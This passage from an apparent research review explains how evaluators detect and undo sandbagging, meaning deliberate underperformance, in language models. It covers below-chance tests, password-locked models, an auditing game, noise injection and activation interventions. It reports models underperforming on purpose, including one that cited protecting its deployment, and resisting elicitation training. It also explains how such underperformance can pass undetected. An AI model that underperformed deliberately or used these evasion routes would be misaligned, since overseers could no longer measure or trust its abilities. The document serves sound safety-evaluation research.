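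[ C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, k) ] / 2⁵⁰,

where C(50, i) is the number of ways to get exactly i right. For k = 17 this is about 0.016, so only one guesser in 60 would score that low.

In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person sees 50 line drawings, then has to pick each one out of a pair, and later repeats the exercise. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who scored 26, 15 and 23 on the three parts. A guesser would score 15 or lower about 0.3% of the time, or about 1% of the time at least once in three tries. The other two scores were close to the 25 expected from guessing.

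A shorter version can work for a single suspicion. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, repeatedly asked a theft suspect which of two small sets of coins was worth more. The suspect chose wrongly more than ten times in a row, and the probability of guessing wrongly ten times in a row is about 0.1%. This reasoning assumes that a suspect who didn't know the answer would guess. A person who honestly believed that more coins always meant more money could also be wrong every time, if the larger set was always worth less. An honest model can likewise do worse than chance on questions with a misleading obvious answer, such as Tang's question about returning a hired car.

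This method uses chance as its outside reference, so it requires no information about the person. It rarely gives a false alarm on suitable questions, but it misses many people who fake. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial share of them deliberately answer at random. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people with reported injuries, toxic exposure or pain and found that below-chance scores were rarest on the Test of Memory Malingering.

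In practice, clinicians use a much higher cut-off on that test because it looks hard but even most people with memory problems do well on it. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* puts the cut-off at 45 out of 50. In an experiment in *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, it caught 16 of the 20 people who had been told to fake and none of those who had not.

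This cut-off depends on knowing how people with real impairments score. *To adjust or not to adjust* finds that a cut-off of 32 on the second part works best for older adults with dementia. A score of 40 would therefore be suspicious in most people but not in someone with dementia. AI evaluators have no comparable group. They could use weaker models, but they would have to assume that those models were performing at their best and that a stronger model's genuine mistakes would resemble theirs.

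### Below-chance tests on language models

Any multiple-choice test has a known chance score, so evaluators can look for below-chance scores in models too. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this on three small models, using 500 ten-option questions from each of four MMLU-Pro subjects. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and guessing would score about 10%. When the models were told to underperform deliberately, none scored below that in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

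Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did get worse, but by choosing E or F 58% of the time, regardless of the right answer. Its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions whose answer was E.

The models' failure to score below chance was not always due to a lack of ability. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, Phi's accuracy fell to between 3.0% and 8.4%, and Qwen's fell to between 2.4% and 5.4% in three of the four subjects. They could evidently recognise many right answers and avoid them, but did not take "underperform" as an instruction to do so. Larger models might, so this result is weak evidence about them.

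Having ten options also makes the test less sensitive. On 50 two-choice questions, a score of 17 is suspiciously low. On 50 ten-option questions, a guesser averages five right and gets one or none right 3.4% of the time, so only a score of zero would be as unusual as 17 on the two-choice test. On problems that require a number or a proof, guessing almost never works, so no score can be meaningfully below chance. Most of the mathematics tests with the largest reasoning gaps are of this kind.

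Llama's preference for E and F suggests looking at the pattern of answers as well as the score. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up by shuffling the options and again found that answers drifted towards particular positions. This pattern is compared with the same model's answers when nobody has told it to underperform. An evaluator who suspects a model of holding back can't be sure of having such answers. The follow-up also acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one.

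## Abilities that comparing quick and extended answers fails to reveal

Evaluators can rarely detect sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, from below-chance scores. They can't detect it from the reasoning gap either, because the gap is only the difference between two scores and doesn't show how much the model held back on both.

### Why the gap can't detect withheld ability

Suppose a model withholds h₀ percentage points on quick answers and h₁ points with reasoning. The evaluator then measures

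[ A(B) − h₁ ] − [ A(0) − h₀ ] = G(B) − (h₁ − h₀).

The result depends only on the difference between h₁ and h₀. The table shows this for a model that can score 40% with quick answers and 80% with reasoning.

| What the model withholds | Quick answers | With reasoning | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| 30 points in both | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 30 points with reasoning only | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
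| 30 points on quick answers only | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Half its right answers in both | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

If a model deliberately scores 30 points below its ability on both quick and extended answers, the measured gap is correct even though both scores are far too low. If it underperforms only on quick answers, the large gap is falsely reassuring because it makes the model seem more dependent on extended reasoning than it is.

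An honest model could produce any of these pairs of scores, so no pair is suspicious by itself. Measuring the gap in log-odds doesn't help. Withholding 30 points in both conditions changes the gap from 1.79 to 2.20, but an honest model that scores 10% and 50% also has a gap of 2.20.

To detect a model that is failing on purpose, an evaluator needs evidence besides its scores on quick and extended answers. With extended reasoning, the text may show that the failure is deliberate. A quick answer has no such text, so the evaluator has to find a way to raise the score.

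### Password-locked models and random noise

To test a method of recovering hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could see what such a model can do by including the password, and they then tried to recover that performance without it.

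The researchers mainly used fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, one correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered without a chain of thought, took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a whole solution gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Recovering withheld quick answers may therefore take many more examples than recovering withheld reasoning.

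The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password. This is a problem for the hardest tests, where an evaluator may have nobody who can supply correct solutions.

If evaluators can at least check answers, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's correct ones. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never answered correctly, because there was too little to reward.

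Adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal hidden abilities without demonstrations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* tested noise of increasing strength and calculated an improvement ratio, the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. The ratio exaggerates gains from low starting scores, since a rise from 2% to 20% gives a ratio of 10. It also tends to exceed 1 by luck, because it uses the best score from several hundred noisy copies.

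The same researchers studied one model, Mistral Large, that nobody had told to underperform. After reading a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics, it solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30. The model also wrote in its reasoning that it was giving a wrong answer to protect its deployment, so the underperformance could be detected without adding noise.

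### An auditing game

In practice, evaluators don't know which models are performing below their ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) recreated this situation with two teams of three or four people at AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

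The tests were BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA Diamond, a programming benchmark, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect player. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest, but could not compare the five models with one another.

The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the smaller Llama. Cedar imitated it on many of the tests, and Oak only on the capture-the-flag tasks. Of the honest models, Baobab and Maple had harmless quirks. Maple, for example, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a larger model.

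The blue team gave a probability that each model was sandbagging, first without being able to train the models and then with training allowed.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Blue team's estimate, no training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
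| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. The blue team got one model right without training and two with it. Taylor and colleagues think these rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but the direction of the errors is clear. After 160 person-hours without training, the team wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

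Reading the models' answers misled the team about both Cedar and Yew. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew's mistakes were genuine, but the team found them suspicious because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size.

Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, on the theory that an honest model shouldn't benefit from them. But honest models often gained as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Prompting succeeded only with Oak, whose score on the capture-the-flag tasks rose 8 points, leading the team to correctly suspect it of sandbagging.

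The team also trained probes to detect deception in the models' activations. The probes' readings were clearly elevated for Cedar, and trusting them would have improved the team's estimates. But quirks in Baobab's writing also triggered the probes, and the team couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of signal apart.

Trying to get the models to incriminate themselves in conversation didn't help either. Even a direct confession would be weak evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports models' answers to 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team made Cedar and Oak, wrongly incriminated itself on three, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six.

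### What one correct demonstration restored

The blue team had another 80 person-hours in which it was allowed to train the models. For each model and test, it picked a task that was difficult for the model, obtained a correct solution from a stronger Claude model, and trained the model on that one solution many times. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team correctly changed its mind.

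The team had no time to train Oak on the capture-the-flag tasks, so it trained Oak on two other tests. It saw no improvement on the capture-the-flag tasks and wrongly lowered its estimate. After the game, the researchers found that one capture-the-flag solution raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Cedar, which held back on a wider range of tasks, had gained 17 points on the capture-the-flag tasks from a single GPQA Diamond solution. An evaluator who suspects a model of holding back on one kind of task therefore needs a demonstration of that kind of task.

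Oak's 35-point rise also overstates how much ability the password lock hid, because entering the password raised the score by only 13 points. The other 22 or so points came from ability that the model didn't normally show even when unlocked, or from something it learned from the demonstration.

Honest models could improve for the same reasons. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could repeat the moves in the demonstration. The team also kept the training stage with the largest improvement on the test, which inflates the apparent gain for both honest and sandbagging models.

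Noise did much worse than it had in 2024. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. A model that scores 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. In models told to underperform, the ratio had typically been around 2.

The game therefore supports using training to recover ability more than using it to identify sandbagging. Someone who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score rose, and a false alarm matters only if it leads someone to accuse the model of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested to remove any underperformance, whatever its cause.

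To correct the reasoning gap in this way, an evaluator would have to train one copy of the model for quick answers, using questions with bare answers, and another for extended reasoning, using questions with full reasoning, then score both on new questions. This could work less well for extended reasoning, because reasoning models often develop their own style, and imitating another model's solutions could disrupt it. The trained score for quick answers could also include skill that the model learned during this training. The evaluator should report the scores from before and after training.

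These results come from one blue team and one set of difficult models, so they can't show how often any method works. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't accuse any honest models.

### Changing the model's internal computation

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can also try to undo the underperformance. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose that early layers add a signal to underperform along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. To find the direction, they compared the model's average activations on 40 questions when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then reset the signal at a single layer to the value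 it has when the model answers honestly.

The choice of layer matters. If the change comes too early, later layers write the signal again, and if it comes too late, the model has already settled on its answer. The researchers measured success as

R = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy).

For a model with 90% honest accuracy and 30% locked accuracy, a score of 87% after the change would recover 57 of the 60 lost percentage points, so R would be 95%. The method restored performance in 28 of 33 runs, and the median R was 96%. It failed at every layer in models whose additional training had spread the underperformance over many layers. Tan and colleagues could unlock those models by inserting stored activations from the password, but an evaluator who had the password could use it directly.

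The most recent work changes attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, recorded the output of every head on 400 questions, once when the model was told to answer correctly and once when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together strongly, and grouped heads that had many connections to each other. In all four models tested, connections within these groups were sparser when the model underperformed.

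The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This raised the MMLU score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24.3% to 53.0%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 27.3% to 64.8%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not improve scores. Across all the models, honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

Scores rose further when the researchers trained a small number of new parameters at the chosen heads, using four correct demonstrations.

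| Model | MMLU score when underperforming | After training at the chosen heads | After the best ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.3% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 76.8% | 74.5% |

The chosen heads' lead over ordinary fine-tuning is small compared with how much the fine-tuning results varied between runs. Their clearer advantage is consistency, since the standard deviation over five runs for Qwen3-32B was 1.3 points with the chosen heads and 19.3 with fine-tuning.

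In all these results, the instructions to underperform were in the prompt. Two password-locked models had instead been trained to underperform, and on these the method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was larger (52.3% against 39.2%, and 51.6% against 21.5%). But putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, gave 57.8% and 51.4%. Two models had further training to resist elicitation. The method scored higher than both fine-tuning and the best simple prompt on one (39.2% against 34.0% and 28.1%) and lower than both on the other (57.1% against 58.4% and 60.8%).

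The method also requires an honest condition for comparison. For the locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues created one by starting the model's answers for it, which recovered part of the hidden ability. A model that held back in every test might not allow such a comparison. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the lost connections cause the underperformance.

Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, and Niyigaba and colleagues switched off heads only at the last token before the answer, so both studies' results concern quick answers. It is unknown whether similar changes would restore ability that a model withholds over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

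### Would a model that chose to underperform be similar?

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers told or trained to underperform. A password-locked model follows a built-in rule and may not represent itself as holding back. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own would have to recognise that it was being tested, decide that a low score served its aims and choose which questions to get wrong.

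If it had to work this out in writing, it could be easier to catch than Cedar. Mistral Large was caught this way. *Propensities Please* (2026) also relies on written reasoning, counting a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a judge model that has read the reasoning finds the error deliberate. This rule separates deliberate errors from honest ones but is of little use for quick answers, which come with no reasoning. The experiment also only partly tests whether the model chooses to sandbag, because the prompt tells it that it should covertly underperform on dangerous-capability tests.

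Such a model may also be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks on a toy task and found that a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove as one added afterwards. Underperformance that developed over a model's whole training might be similarly hard to remove.

A model might also resist the training itself. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold an ability. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed to restore it, but fine-tuning on correct examples restored it quickly. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a flat score during such training doesn't prove that the ability is missing. They also found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about their situation, but were less inclined to act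 on that reasoning.

Sandbagging may be easier to detect in today's models than the failures in the auditing game suggest, because these models would probably have to reason about it in text that evaluators can read. Fine-tuning may work less well on future models that actively resist it than it has in tests so far. Fine-tuning on correct examples still has the best record of the methods tested, but the score it produces is a lower bound on ability.

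### Causes of a misleading gap

Deliberate underperformance can widen or narrow the gap, while most other common errors each shift it in only one direction. Errors can also cancel out, as when reasoning leaks into some quick answers and an unfamiliar format causes mistakes in others. The gap may then look plausible even though the quick-answer score is unreliable. An evaluator should therefore check for each cause separately, even when the gap seems reasonable.

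| Cause | Effect on the measured gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning leaks into quick answers | Too small | Count the tokens in each reply, including hidden ones, and compare with forced answers |
| The reasoning budget is too small | Too small | Raise the budget until accuracy levels off, and report how many runs were unfinished |
| The model has memorised answers | Too small | Use new problems, and see whether quick-answer accuracy falls as difficulty rises |
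| The quick-answer format is unfamiliar | Too large | Show solved examples with bare answers, accept correct answers in any form, and compare short requested answers with forced ones |
| The model underperforms deliberately | Too large if it withholds more on quick answers, too small if it withholds more with reasoning, unchanged if it withholds the same number of points in both | Fine-tune on correct examples of the same task in each condition and test again, without treating a rise as proof of intent |
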